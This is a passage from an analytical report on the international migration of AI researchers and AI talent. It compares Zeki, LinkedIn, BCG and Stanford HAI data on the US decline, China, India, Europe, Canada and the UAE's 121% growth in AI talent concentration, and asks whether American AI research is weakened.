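*Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (BCG, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much wider group, people with doctorates. The number who moved abroad fell by 19% in 2025, to about 164,000, but the US share of those moves rose. That share should have fallen if people with doctorates were choosing other countries over the United States.

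A switch from the United States to other countries is slightly more plausible among what BCG calls AI talent, graduates with at least one skill such as computer vision or PyTorch, a programming tool for building AI models. Their moves fell by 12%, and this was the only one of BCG's four groups in which the United States didn't widen its lead. But neither this group nor BCG's group of people with doctorates closely matches Zeki's, because the doctorates can be in any subject and many of the AI workers have never done research.

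Top AI researchers were becoming more likely to stay in their home countries before the American decline began. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that 42% of them worked outside their home country in 2022, down from 55% in 2019. Yet in Zeki's data, net flow into the United States peaked in 2022. Because the field was growing, the number of researchers working abroad could rise even as their share fell. For example, 55% of 1,000 researchers is 550 people, while 42% of 2,000 is 840.

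### China

Zeki leaves out China. The best evidence for China is the Carnegie Endowment's finding that a growing share of Chinese-trained researchers work there. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) quotes Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study. He calls China's AI industry "formidable" and considers pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's.

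If Ma is right about pay, researchers in China have lost one of their main reasons to leave. A new graduate in Beijing might put up with a visa lottery and live far from her parents if she could earn three times as much in California. At equal pay, she would need another reason to go, such as a particular laboratory or more computing power. But "pretty comparable" is one expert's impression, and it may apply only to the best-known companies.

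Several prominent researchers have gone back to China from the United States:

- **Zhu Songchun**, who works on computer vision, left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020. He now runs a state-backed AI institute there.
- **Wu Yonghui** left Google in early 2025 to lead research on AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.
- **Yao Shunyu** left OpenAI for Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

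The News International uses a different example, Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, who returned to China after finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. He left as a recent graduate rather than an established employee of an American company, and well before the decline in Zeki's data began.

These cases get attention because the people are famous, so they are poor evidence of how common such moves are. The Carnegie Endowment's earlier study, in which only ten of 100 Chinese researchers went home in six years, is better evidence. At that rate, returns from the United States can explain only a small part of China's growth. Most of it must come from people who never left or who went back soon after their studies.

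The Chinese government has also tried to bring researchers home. Its best-known program, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered research money and help with housing to scientists abroad. Officials stopped publicizing it around 2018, after American investigators began to treat participation as a security risk, so its later results are hard to judge. In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for foreigners, which lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer.

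New exit restrictions for people who violate China's export controls also took effect on 15 September 2026, according to The News International. They came too late to affect the 2025 figures. But a higher retention rate in future could partly reflect researchers who want to leave and can't, so it would be weaker evidence that China had become more attractive.

### India

India had the largest net loss among Zeki's 21 countries in 2025, at 16.9 people a month. Stanford HAI nevertheless describes India as "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent", referring to the direction of change.

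India's largest loss was probably around 300 people a month. Stanford HAI doesn't give the figure, but the scale on its chart extends to a loss of 350. According to the web version of the chapter, India's "sharply negative flow" rebounded near the end of the series. The table compares an assumed loss of 300 with the American peak.

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly net flow at its most extreme | about −300 | +324.6 |
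| Monthly net flow in 2025 | −16.9 | +26.0 |
| Change | about +283 | −299 |
| Reduction in size | about 94% | 92% |

If the assumption is right, India's improvement is nearly as large as the whole American decline. This is what one would expect if Indian researchers had stayed in India, or gone back, instead of moving to a third country. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If India's worst loss was only 200 people a month, the loss has still shrunk by 92%, and the improvement equals about three fifths of the American decline.

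The change matters for India. A loss of 300 people a month is 3,600 a year, or 7% of the 50,460 top AI authors and inventors now in the country. The recorded loss in 2025 was 203 people, or 0.4%, though the true number may be higher because of late profile updates.

"Net absorber" is still a forecast for India, because more AI researchers left the country than arrived in 2025. Its net loss has shrunk to near zero, but it might stay there for years without becoming a net gain.

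There is little evidence that India is attracting foreigners, although the term also suggests this. BCG found that most people moving to India came from the United States, the United Kingdom, the UAE and Canada, all countries with many Indian residents, and concluded that they were mainly Indians going home. It inferred this from where people had lived, not from their nationality, but no other explanation seems likely.

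India is also still losing skilled workers in general. In BCG's data for 2025, about 357,000 highly skilled people left India and 132,000 arrived, the largest net loss of any country. In *India's AI playbook*, a brief for the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, Ray (2026) also describes India as a leading exporter of scientists and engineers, although its government has recently adopted policies to keep and attract them. The near balance in Zeki's data applies to a much smaller group. AI researchers may move differently from other skilled workers, or Zeki's 2025 data may be missing many of the moves.

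Some Indian researchers were already choosing to stay before the American decline. MacroPolo found that nearly all AI researchers with an undergraduate degree from India worked abroad in 2019, but that a fifth worked in India by 2022. Border closures during the pandemic may have contributed to this change. Indian authors were also a small part of MacroPolo's sample.

There is less evidence about why Indian researchers stay. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) concludes that they stay because the United States has become less accessible, not because India has improved. Zeki records where people work but not why, so its data would look the same if they had found better jobs in Bangalore.

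ThePrint reports that Microsoft and Amazon have pledged a combined $52.5 billion for AI and other operations in India. These pledges can't have kept many researchers in the country in 2025, because both companies made them that December (ThePrint dates Microsoft's a year too early). Much of the money is for data centers, which employ few researchers. A better way to test whether investment is keeping researchers in India would be to count the research jobs that companies and universities there have created since 2022.

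### Canada, Europe and Saudi Arabia

The table shows Zeki's net flows for some other countries in 2025. The last column compares each country's gain or loss over twelve months with its number of top AI authors and inventors.

| Country | Net flow per month | Over 12 months | Relative to stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.2 | +62 | +0.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | +3.1 | +37 | +1.1% |
| Spain | +2.6 | +31 | +0.3% |
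| Denmark | +2.1 | +25 | +0.6% |
| Switzerland | +0.3 | +3 | less than +0.1% |
| Germany | −2.4 | −29 | −0.1% |
| Singapore | −2.6 | −31 | −0.5% |
| Brazil | −3.6 | −43 | −0.4% |
| Canada | −7.1 | −85 | −0.3% |

These numbers are much smaller than the change in the American figure, which fell by about 104 people a month in the last year alone. That drop is twenty times the British net gain, the largest outside the United States. The flows are so small that a single employer can change a country's position. If a company moved a team of 40 from Munich to Copenhagen, it would more than double Denmark's gain and Germany's loss.

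Canada is the strongest evidence that researchers are not simply going elsewhere. It has well-known AI research centers in Toronto and Montreal, and many people who can't get an American visa would consider it first. Yet it went from a strong net gain of AI researchers around 2020 to a net loss while the American gain was falling sharply. Canada's tighter immigration rules, including a cap on foreign students that began in 2024, may have contributed. BCG also found that Canada's share of the world's mobile talent has been shrinking.

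BCG found the same for the United Kingdom. This and Britain's gain in Zeki's data can both be true, because a country can gain people while its share of arrivals falls. For example, if Britain's arrivals dropped from 100 to 80 and its departures from 90 to 60, its net gain would double from 10 to 20.

Saudi Arabia had the largest gain relative to its size. Stanford HAI attributes "incremental gains" in the Middle East and North Africa to government policy and investment. The three Middle Eastern countries in Zeki's data, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Israel, had a combined net gain of only 45 people over the year, because Israel lost 23.

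Continental Europe has done a little better than Canada, but mostly by keeping its researchers. Excluding Britain, the European countries in Zeki's data had a combined net loss of 11 people. Pal and colleagues found that the share of AI professionals who trained domestically was rising in Germany, Finland and Switzerland, and suggest that spending on education is producing stronger local talent.

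That share can also rise because fewer foreigners come. Suppose a country has 600 AI workers trained domestically and 400 trained abroad. If the number trained abroad falls to 300, the domestic share rises from 60% to 67% with no new graduates. This is a real possibility in Europe, since Pal and colleagues report that France's visas for salaried workers fell by nearly 16% in one year.

They expect more Indian-trained professionals to come to the European Union after its recent free trade agreement with India, which makes it easier for technology workers to move. If that happens, India's net loss could grow again even if the American gain stayed low, and some researchers would be going to Europe instead of the United States.

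### Researchers per inhabitant

Switzerland and Singapore lead Stanford HAI's ranking, with about 110 top AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants. Sweden follows with 80.6, then Finland and the Netherlands with 77.6 each and Canada with 76.2. If the United States matched Switzerland's rate, it would have about 376,000 of these researchers instead of 220,520.

The ranking shows how large AI research is relative to each country's population. For a small country, that can matter more than the total because it suggests that its universities and companies can find AI expertise locally. The figures also include foreigners who arrived many years ago.

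The number of AI researchers per inhabitant does not measure current migration. Switzerland and Singapore have almost the same number per inhabitant, but in 2025 Switzerland gained three researchers and Singapore lost 31. Canada ranks sixth on this measure and had the second-largest net loss. A country can also rise in the ranking without any migration if more of its own graduates publish AI research.

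Small populations make the ranking sensitive to individual employers. If a company opened a laboratory with 500 AI researchers in Zurich, the Swiss figure would rise by about 5.5 per 100,000 people, while the same laboratory in California would raise the American figure by about 0.15. India has many AI researchers but only about 3.5 per 100,000 people because its population is so large.

### Recruitment programs

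Since early 2025, European governments and Canada have set up programs to recruit foreign scientists, partly in response to American research cuts. Most of these programs are open to many fields, so AI researchers will be only some of the people they attract.

| Program | Announced | Budget | Recruitment target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Place for Science, Aix-Marseille University | March 2025 | €15 million | About 20 researchers |
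| Choose Europe for Science, European Union | May 2025 | €500 million for 2025 to 2027 | None |
| Global Talent Fund, United Kingdom | June 2025 | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80 researchers, including team members |
| Global Impact+ Research Talent Initiative, Canada | December 2025 | C$1.7 billion over 12 years | More than 1,000 researchers |

Under the European Union's program, the European Research Council, which funds basic research, can give scientists who move to the EU up to €2 million extra to set up a laboratory, double the previous limit. President Emmanuel Macron promised another €100 million from France on the day the EU announced its program. The EU's €500 million comes to about €167 million a year, little more than 1% of what the EU spends annually through Horizon Europe, its main research program.

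Britain's fund covers relocation and research costs. Divided among 60 to 80 people, it provides £675,000 to £900,000 each over five years. That could win over a professor who has lost an American grant, but it is unlikely to attract someone OpenAI or Google wants to hire. Even if the fund met its target and recruited only AI researchers, it would bring in about as many people in five years as Britain's net gain of 62 in 2025.

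Canada's program is much larger and also pays for laboratories and for awards to doctoral students and postdocs. If it recruited 1,000 AI researchers over twelve years, it would add about seven a month, enough to cancel out Canada's net loss in 2025. But only some of its recruits will work on AI, and the government announced the program in the last month covered by Zeki's data.

Governments have publicized budgets and targets much more than the number of people who have moved. Aix-Marseille University is an exception. It received almost 300 applications, and its first eight researchers arrived from the United States in June 2025. The applications show that many scientists were at least interested in leaving, but the university had money for only about one in fifteen applicants.

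## What does the UAE's 121% growth in AI talent concentration mean?

The share of LinkedIn members in the UAE who count as AI talent more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, from roughly 0.3% to 0.7%. That was the fastest growth in LinkedIn's sample, but the UAE's share is still below that of the United States. The share can also rise without anyone moving to the country. LinkedIn's migration figures do show AI workers moving to the UAE, but very few of the leading researchers Zeki tracks have moved there.

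### How Emirati officials and newspapers presented it

Sheikh Saif bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's deputy prime minister and interior minister, announced the result on X in May 2026. According to Gulf News' *UAE records world’s highest increase in AI talent concentration over six years*, he credited the country's leadership for making human development and attracting talent national priorities.

Sheikh Saif gave the figure correctly, as growth in AI talent concentration. Gulf News then described the ten leading countries as the world's "fastest-growing destinations", which suggests that people are moving there, but the ranking doesn't measure migration.

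Emirati media had already covered the AI Index in April. *UAE ranks among leading global AI hubs in AI Index 2026* (2026), by the state news agency WAM, reported that AI talent concentration had risen by "more than 100 percent." Khan's *UAE among top nations for AI adoption and talent amid investment boost* focused more on how many people use AI and how many job advertisements ask for AI skills. In June, Jassem's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) used LinkedIn's migration figures, which are better evidence that the UAE attracts people.

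### What makes the share rise

Growth of 121% multiplies the UAE's share by 2.21, or by about 1.14 a year for six years. Because the share is AI talent divided by all LinkedIn members, its growth depends on two numbers:

growth factor of the share = growth factor of AI talent ÷ growth factor of LinkedIn membership

The table shows three ways an invented country could get the same 121% growth.

| | Members | AI talent | Share |
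|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,000,000 | 3,200 | 0.32% |
| 2025, if 3,870 residents add AI skills | 1,000,000 | 7,070 | 0.71% |
| 2025, if 3,900 AI workers arrive from abroad | 1,003,900 | 7,100 | 0.71% |
| 2025, if membership doubles and AI talent grows 4.4 times | 2,000,000 | 14,140 | 0.71% |

If LinkedIn's membership in the UAE grew quickly, the number of AI workers there grew by much more than 121%. Neither LinkedIn nor Stanford HAI gives the membership figures needed to check this.

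A software developer in Dubai can meet LinkedIn's definition of AI talent by adding "machine learning" and "deep learning" to her profile, even if her job hasn't changed. LinkedIn also counts anyone who has ever held an AI job, so a data scientist who becomes a real estate agent is still included. People therefore enter the category more easily than they leave it, which pushes up the share of AI talent almost everywhere.

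The UAE was also among the countries where members' AI engineering skills grew fastest, along with Chile and South Africa, according to Khan. This suggests that residents updating their profiles contributed to the 121%, although newcomers bring skills too. *LinkedIn data*, the OECD's methodological note, gives a narrower definition that counts only members who work in an AI job. If the UAE's share also doubled by that definition, residents adding skills to their profiles could not be the main explanation.

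The share also depends on how many LinkedIn members don't work in AI. Operations is the largest job function among LinkedIn members in the UAE, at 21.4%, according to TradeArabia's *UAE hiring momentum returns after early-2026 volatility* (2026). If many hotel and warehouse managers joined LinkedIn, the UAE's AI talent concentration would fall even if no AI workers left. Stanford HAI advises caution with the measure because the proportion of people who use LinkedIn varies between countries.

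### Fast growth from a low base

The UAE does not appear in the AI Index's chart of the 15 highest concentrations. Israel is first with 2.10%, followed by Singapore with 1.82% and Luxembourg with 1.60%, and Cyprus is last with 0.95%. If LinkedIn ranked the UAE, its concentration was below 0.95% in 2025 and, given the 121% growth, below about 0.43% in 2019 (0.95 ÷ 2.21).

A chart of concentration by gender gives a better estimate. It shows 0.68% for one gender and 0.72% for the other in the UAE, so the overall share was probably about 0.7%. It could be slightly lower, because the chart leaves out members whose gender LinkedIn can't infer. India's overall share, for example, is a little below both of its gender figures. Dividing 0.7% by 2.21 gives about 0.32% for 2019.

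The same method gives 2019 figures for other countries. The 15th fastest-growing country grew by 75%, and the United States and Israel are not in the top 15, so each grew by at most that much.

| | 2019 | 2025 | Growth | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.46% | 1.01% | 120% | 0.55 |
| Cyprus | 0.45% | 0.95% | 112% | 0.50 |
| United Arab Emirates | about 0.32% | about 0.70% | 121% | about 0.38 |
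| United States | at least 0.50% | 0.88% | at most 75% | at most 0.38 |
| Israel | at least 1.20% | 2.10% | at most 75% | at most 0.90 |

India and Cyprus both gained more percentage points than the UAE. The same gain in points produces a higher growth rate in a country that starts lower. If Israel had added the UAE's 0.38 points to reach 2.10%, its growth would have been only 22%.

Saudi Arabia, which ranked third with 113% growth, also started from a low share. Its 2025 figures by gender are 0.48% and 0.76%, which suggests an overall share of 0.2% to 0.4% in 2019.

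### First among how many?

"First globally" means first among the places LinkedIn sampled for the AI Index. The appendix lists 48 places, which do not include mainland China, Pakistan, Egypt or Nigeria.

The UAE's lead is also tiny. AI talent concentration grew by 120% in India, 113% in Saudi Arabia, 112% in Cyprus and 111% in Portugal. The UAE started at 0.32%, and its growth would have matched India's if its 2025 share had been 0.003 percentage points lower, which is three in every 100,000 LinkedIn members. LinkedIn periodically revises how it classifies skills, and a small change could reverse the order.

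The AI Index 2026 probably overstates how widespread the growth was. It states that AI talent concentration grew by at least 75% in all countries in the sample, but this almost certainly describes only the 15 countries in its chart. A note explains that the chart shows only the top 15, and Turkey ranks fifteenth with 75%. The other 33 of the 48 places in the sample therefore grew by 75% or less, so the statement could be true of them only if they all grew by almost exactly 75%.

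### How much of the growth came from migration?

The countries with the fastest growth have very different migration records. The table shows LinkedIn's net AI talent migration per 10,000 members in 2025. The figures come from the AI Index's line chart because its bar chart leaves out countries with net losses.

| | Growth in concentration, 2019 to 2025 | Net AI talent migration, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
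| United Arab Emirates | 121% | +6.52 |
| India | 120% | −1.28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 113% | +2.02 |
| Cyprus | 112% | +2.93 |
| Portugal | 111% | +0.20 |
| Indonesia | 108% | −0.09 |
| Brazil | 107% | −0.05 |

Fast growth in AI talent concentration is poor evidence of immigration. India nearly matched the UAE's growth while losing AI workers to other countries. Luxembourg attracts more AI workers than anywhere else relative to its membership, but it isn't among the 15 countries where concentration grew fastest.

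Unlike India, the UAE is clearly gaining AI workers through migration. It ranks second in net AI talent migration, with 4.40 per 10,000 members on the bar chart that Emirati media quote. About 70 in every 10,000 members there are AI talent, so migration added roughly 6% to the UAE's AI workforce in 2025, compared with 1.4% in the United States.

Each net arrival per 10,000 members adds 0.01 percentage points to the share. An exact calculation would need a migration figure for every year since 2019, but the published figures give a rough range. *UAE ranks third globally in attracting AI talent* (Obeidat, 2024) cites 1.48 per 10,000 from the 2024 AI Index, and the next edition of the Index gave 4.13.

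| Assumed net migration per 10,000 members | Added to the share by 2025 | Portion of the 0.38-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48 a year from 2020 to 2023, then 4.13 and 4.40 | 0.14 points | 38% |
| 4.40 every year | 0.26 points | 69% |
| 6.52 every year | 0.39 points | All of it |

Migration probably explains between a third and two thirds of the growth. The highest estimate is unlikely because it assumes that as many people came during the pandemic as in 2025. The lowest may be too low because LinkedIn seems to have changed its method between the 2024 and 2025 editions, when the figures for both the UAE and Luxembourg more than doubled (Luxembourg's rose from 3.67 to 8.92). The rest of the UAE's growth would have come from residents who learned AI skills, took AI jobs, or already had AI skills and joined LinkedIn.

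BCG also found that nearly 194,000 people with at least a bachelor's degree moved to the UAE in 2025, about 6% of all such moves worldwide. By its count, the UAE is close to overtaking Britain as the second most popular destination for AI talent, which BCG defines even more broadly than LinkedIn does.

### Few leading researchers

The UAE has 3,090 top AI authors and inventors, the fewest in Zeki's data. But it has 28.4 per 100,000 inhabitants, slightly more than France (27.5) and less than half the American figure (64.8). Saudi Arabia has slightly more in total, 3,430, but a much larger population.

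Stanford HAI reports that the UAE gained a net 2.58 top AI authors and inventors a month in 2025, or 31 over the year. Only the United States, Britain and Saudi Arabia gained more, and Spain gained the same number. The 31 people increased the UAE's total by 1%, compared with a 0.14% increase for the United States.

The UAE's share of the world's AI workforce is also small in an older ranking. Ibrahim (2025), in *UAE ranks first for AI talent density in Middle East*, reported that the International Finance Forum's index ranked the UAE 16th in the world for AI talent density. The forum estimated that the country had 0.7% of about three million AI workers worldwide, which would be 21,000 people. That is almost seven times Zeki's count, mainly because the forum counted a much broader group, of which only about a third are technical research and development experts.

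The UAE seems to be attracting many more people who apply AI in companies than people who invent new methods. That could still be a success for the government, since a bank in Dubai gains more from a good machine learning engineer than from a famous theorist, but it is different from building a research center that competes with California.

### The policies that get the credit

Emirati officials and media credit a long list of policies. Many of them began too late to explain much of the growth since 2019.

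| Policy | Start | Could it explain growth from 2019 to 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | 2017 | Possibly, though it is too broad to test |
| Long-term "golden" visas | 2019 | Possibly, by attracting and keeping foreigners |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | First students in 2021 | A small part |
| UAE-US AI Campus | Announced in May 2025 | Very little |
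| AI lessons in every school grade | 2025–26 school year | No |

The visas are the most plausible of these causes. An ordinary UAE work visa depends on an employer and has to be renewed every few years. A golden visa lasts up to ten years and lets its holder change jobs or start a company without losing the right to stay. That is a real advantage for an Indian engineer who could wait more than a decade for an American green card. The UAE also has no personal income tax, but it had none in 2019 either, so tax alone doesn't explain why the share began to rise faster.

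In a joint report in August 2026, LinkedIn and the UAE's Ministry of Foreign Trade attributed the country's strong migration figures to long-term visas. According to TradeArabia, the foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said the results "confirm the success of the country's economic policies". Al Zeyoudi is also in charge of attracting talent, so he was judging his own work. The report's figures show that people came, but not that they came because of the visas. To show that, the government would have to publish how many AI workers hold golden visas and compare them with similar workers who narrowly missed qualifying.

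The website AI in Arabia names MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, as one of four causes of the doubling, along with the national strategy, hiring by companies such as the AI firm G42, and programs to train Emirati citizens. A university of its size could hardly have doubled the country's AI workforce, as LinkedIn defines it, on its own. If the UAE had five million LinkedIn members throughout the period, a rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean 19,000 more AI workers. MBZUAI would have supplied 1,000 of them if it produced 200 graduates a year for five years and they all stayed.

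The university could matter much more in Zeki's data, where 100 professors recruited from abroad would make up about 3% of all top AI authors and inventors in the country. WAM also cites Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the Falcon AI models, but an institute can do good research with a small staff.

State investment is difficult to assess because the AI Index counts only private money. The UAE received $4.24 billion in private investment between 2013 and 2025, the 15th-highest total in the world, but this leaves out most of the government's spending. The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, led by G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser. The government announced the campus only in 2025, and data centers employ few researchers once they are running.

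Employers' demand for AI skills has grown. The consulting firm PwC estimated that AI roles made up 3.2% of UAE job advertisements in 2025, up from 1% in 2021 (Ibrahim, 2026, *UAE emerges as one of world's fastest-growing AI talent markets*). The AI Index's figure for 2025 is 2.87%, slightly above the 2.6% for the United States. The UAE is less unusual in LinkedIn's hiring data, where AI hiring grew 8.6% faster than overall hiring in 2025, about the same as in the United States (9.0%).

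The best reason to doubt that policy explains most of the 121% growth is that Portugal, Indonesia and Brazil also more than doubled their shares, without anything like the UAE's spending or visas. If the UAE had grown only as fast as Turkey, its share would have reached 0.55% instead of 0.70%. Policy could plausibly account for that difference, or for more if the UAE would otherwise have grown even more slowly. Policy is a more plausible explanation for the UAE's high net migration, which few other countries share.

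### The war with Iran

The AI Index's talent figures all end in 2025, before the war reached the Gulf around the end of February 2026. The 121% growth that Sheikh Saif publicized in May therefore doesn't include any effect of Iran's attack on the UAE.

Hiring fell sharply at first. *UAE Jobs 2026* (Pillai, 2026) reported that in March, vacancies on the recruitment site GulfTalent were down 24% from February and jobseeker registrations were down 35%. MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026) reported that far fewer migrant workers were leaving for the Gulf from the usual source countries. Most of these workers do not work in AI.

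People seem to have returned quickly. Dubai's population fell by 61,000 at the height of the war, but by August it was 157,000 higher than at the start of the year (Christou, 2026, *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war*). Foreign workers across the Gulf had largely stayed, according to Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026), although the headline suggests that some had little choice. Employers were still cautious about hiring in July, but technology workers remained in demand (Nagraj, 2026, *Hiring in the UAE 'temporarily' down, but likely to pick up soon*).

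LinkedIn described hiring and migration as volatile in early 2026 and improving by June. The improvement could be anything from a partial recovery to a new record, and LinkedIn did not give separate results for AI workers.

The damage to AI infrastructure is easier to see. Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in September, months after being hit, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026) cites people familiar with the project who say the UAE is also likely to replace its planned 10-square-mile AI campus with data centers spread around the country, some perhaps underground. In October the chip company Nvidia said that AI plans in the region "have not changed", according to *AI plans 'have not changed'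 in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026), but Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it hopes to sell the chips.

The war has probably made the UAE less attractive to some AI workers, but there is no good evidence yet that many have left. If the next AI Index reports only concentration, it may not show whether they have. Net migration would be a better measure, because concentration could rise even while the UAE was losing AI workers. Suppose the country has a million LinkedIn members, including 7,000 AI workers. If 5% of the AI workers and 10% of everyone else leave, the number of AI workers falls to 6,650, but their share rises from 0.70% to 0.74%.

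### Why 121% and −89% do not describe one movement of people

The two figures differ in almost every respect, so they don't show the same researchers leaving one country's total and joining another's.

| | UAE, +121% | United States, −89% |
|---|---|---|
| Source | LinkedIn | Zeki |
| People | Members with AI skills or jobs | Top AI authors and inventors |
| What changed | Share of all LinkedIn members | Monthly arrivals minus departures, most likely |
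| Period | 2019 to 2025 | 2017 to 2025 |
| Can it change if nobody moves? | Yes | Only by falling to zero |

A country's AI talent concentration can grow while its net gain of leading researchers falls, as apparently happened in the United States in 2025.

In Zeki's data, the United States gained about 2,500 fewer researchers in 2025 than in 2017, while the UAE's net gain in 2025 was 31. Even if all 31 would otherwise have gone to the United States, they would account for about 1% of the American decline.

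LinkedIn's figures make the UAE look stronger, but mostly relative to its size. If all of the country's roughly 11 million inhabitants were on LinkedIn, its 2025 net gain of 4.40 per 10,000 members would be about 4,800 AI workers. If the United States had 200 million members, its gain would be about five times as large.

Some AI workers have surely chosen Dubai or Abu Dhabi over California, but neither headline figure shows how many. LinkedIn's method starts with moves between pairs of countries, so the company could publish how many AI workers moved in each direction between the United States and the UAE each year.

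## Does the decline weaken American AI research?

The decline has probably done little damage to American AI research so far, because even several years of low migration barely change the number of researchers in the country. A lasting loss of foreign doctoral students would be more serious, but it would not noticeably reduce that number until the 2030s.

The case for concern rests on four claims:

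- People born abroad do a large share of American AI research.
- The country needs new arrivals to replace those who leave.
- Americans can't quickly take their place.
- Having fewer researchers leads to worse research.

Strong evidence shows how much the United States relies on foreigners, but there is only weak evidence about what happens to AI research when fewer of them come.

### How much American AI depends on immigrants

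People on temporary visas earned 62% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2024). *America's Self-Inflicted Brain Drain*, an article in the journal Intereconomics, reports that 59% of the AI PhDs working in American industry had been international students. Both figures likely exclude immigrants who had green cards before they began their degrees, so the foreign-born share is probably higher.

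The reliance extends well beyond AI. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026) found in *Brain Freeze* that people born abroad hold 49% of the STEM jobs done by PhDs and account for 62% of the growth in those jobs since 2000.

Immigrants also founded 60% of the top American AI startups, according to *Keeping our Promises*, Neufeld's (2026) testimony to Congress. Neufeld works at the Institute for Progress, a research group that favors more skilled immigration. He said that over 70% of the immigrant founders of such startups first came on student visas. According to *Brain Freeze*, however, 70% of the top AI companies have a founder who came as a student. That can't be true of the same companies if only 60% have an immigrant founder.

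These figures can't show how many of the companies would exist without immigrants. If a founder had stayed in Bangalore, an American might have started a similar company, or nobody might have.

### How many foreign PhDs stay

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, surveys people with American doctorates to find out where they live. The table combines NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas* (2025) with an older NCSES table for separate fields.

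| Graduates on temporary visas | Years since doctorate | Still in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 4 to 6 | 73% |
| From China | 4 to 6 | 83% |
| From India | 4 to 6 | 86% |
| From South Korea | 4 to 6 | 50% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | About 5 | 79% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | About 10 | 63% |

The last two rows describe different graduating classes, so people leaving between the fifth and tenth years may not explain the whole gap between them. The true rates may also be somewhat lower, because people who have moved abroad are less likely to answer an American survey.

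Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, avoided that problem by tracing graduates through the addresses on their papers. They found that 25% of STEM PhDs who remained active in science left the United States within 15 years, as did between 20% and 30% of those in AI. These rates look better than the NCSES figures partly because they include American graduates, who rarely leave. The number of leavers was about half the number of foreign graduates, and some leavers were Americans, so at least half of the foreign graduates must have stayed.

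Departures on this scale are normal, as the rates have been stable for decades. But if nobody new came, the United States would slowly lose its foreign-trained researchers.

The United States still benefits from the scientists who leave. Shvadron and colleagues looked at which countries' patents cite their papers. American patent owners made about 70% of the citations to papers published before a scientist left and 50% of the citations to papers published afterward. The new home country's share rose from 2% to only 10%. But patent citations measure the use of published science, and much of what a researcher contributes to a company like OpenAI never appears in a paper.

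### Can others fill the gap?

American students can't fill it soon. Someone who started college in autumn 2026 would finish a doctorate in about 2035.

It is less clear whether more Americans would eventually choose the field. Most studies have found that growth in foreign enrollment did not reduce the number of Americans studying STEM, and foreign students' tuition sometimes paid for more places. Clemens and colleagues infer that a fall in foreign enrollment would not draw more Americans in.

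Some studies, however, did find that foreign students displaced Americans at the most selective research universities, where places are limited. This matters for AI because these universities train many leading AI researchers. If MIT enrolled ten fewer foreign students in its AI doctorates, it would probably offer some of those places to Americans. For each place filled this way, MIT would lose only the difference in ability between the student it preferred and the one who enrolled.

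Researchers trained abroad could also replace some of the missing graduates. Employers registered more than 358,000 candidates for 85,000 H-1B visas in 2025, according to Neufeld. A visa that an American-trained graduate doesn't use will therefore go to someone else, though that person may be an ordinary programmer rather than an AI researcher.

### Do fewer researchers mean worse research?

At the Brookings event, Perrault argued that the size of a country's skilled workforce matters more than its investment or publications, because these mostly reflect how many people are working on AI. This is plausible, but quantity is a poor guide to influence. Stanford HAI reports that China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12%, yet US patents have received over half of the citations to AI patents since 2010. Inventors tend to cite patents from their own country,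 which may explain part of the difference.

The concern has some historical support. *America's Self-Inflicted Brain Drain* cites research finding that immigration quotas in the 1920s caused a 68% "relative decline" in American patenting. The decline is relative because the research compared fields that had relied on the excluded immigrants with fields that had not; total American patenting did not fall by two thirds.

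Clemens and colleagues estimate that a lasting one-third cut in foreign STEM graduates would cost the economy $240 billion to $481 billion a year after a decade. They extrapolate from the growth of American cities between 1990 and 2010, when few of those graduates worked on AI. Their estimate is a reason to worry about the economy, but it can't be used to work out how many AI discoveries the country would lose.

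A few exceptional people may also matter more than the total number who move. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, argues that elite researchers and founders may still have the connections and money to move. He expects students and mid-career engineers to move less, so that less of "the tacit layer", his term for the know-how people pick up by working together, moves with them.

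But many exceptional researchers first came as students, before anyone knew how good they would be. *America's Self-Inflicted Brain Drain* describes a study which found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programs after tensions between the United States and China rose. The drop was concentrated among the most talented students, who had the most alternatives. If that is typical, the loss of talent could be larger than the fall in numbers.

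Computing power and money may limit progress more than staff do. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments. If it hires another 100 researchers but buys no chips, each researcher will have half as many chips, so output will probably fall well short of doubling. Perrault mentioned a claim that technology companies would now rather spend their capital on hardware and data centers than on people. The United States has far more private money for such spending than China.

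A 2025 report from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, took the opposite view. Rogelberg quotes its warning that China's ability to train its own researchers is a challenge that "export controls and computing investments alone cannot address". Chips and researchers are probably both scarce, since companies would be unlikely to pay leading researchers so much if computing power were the only constraint.

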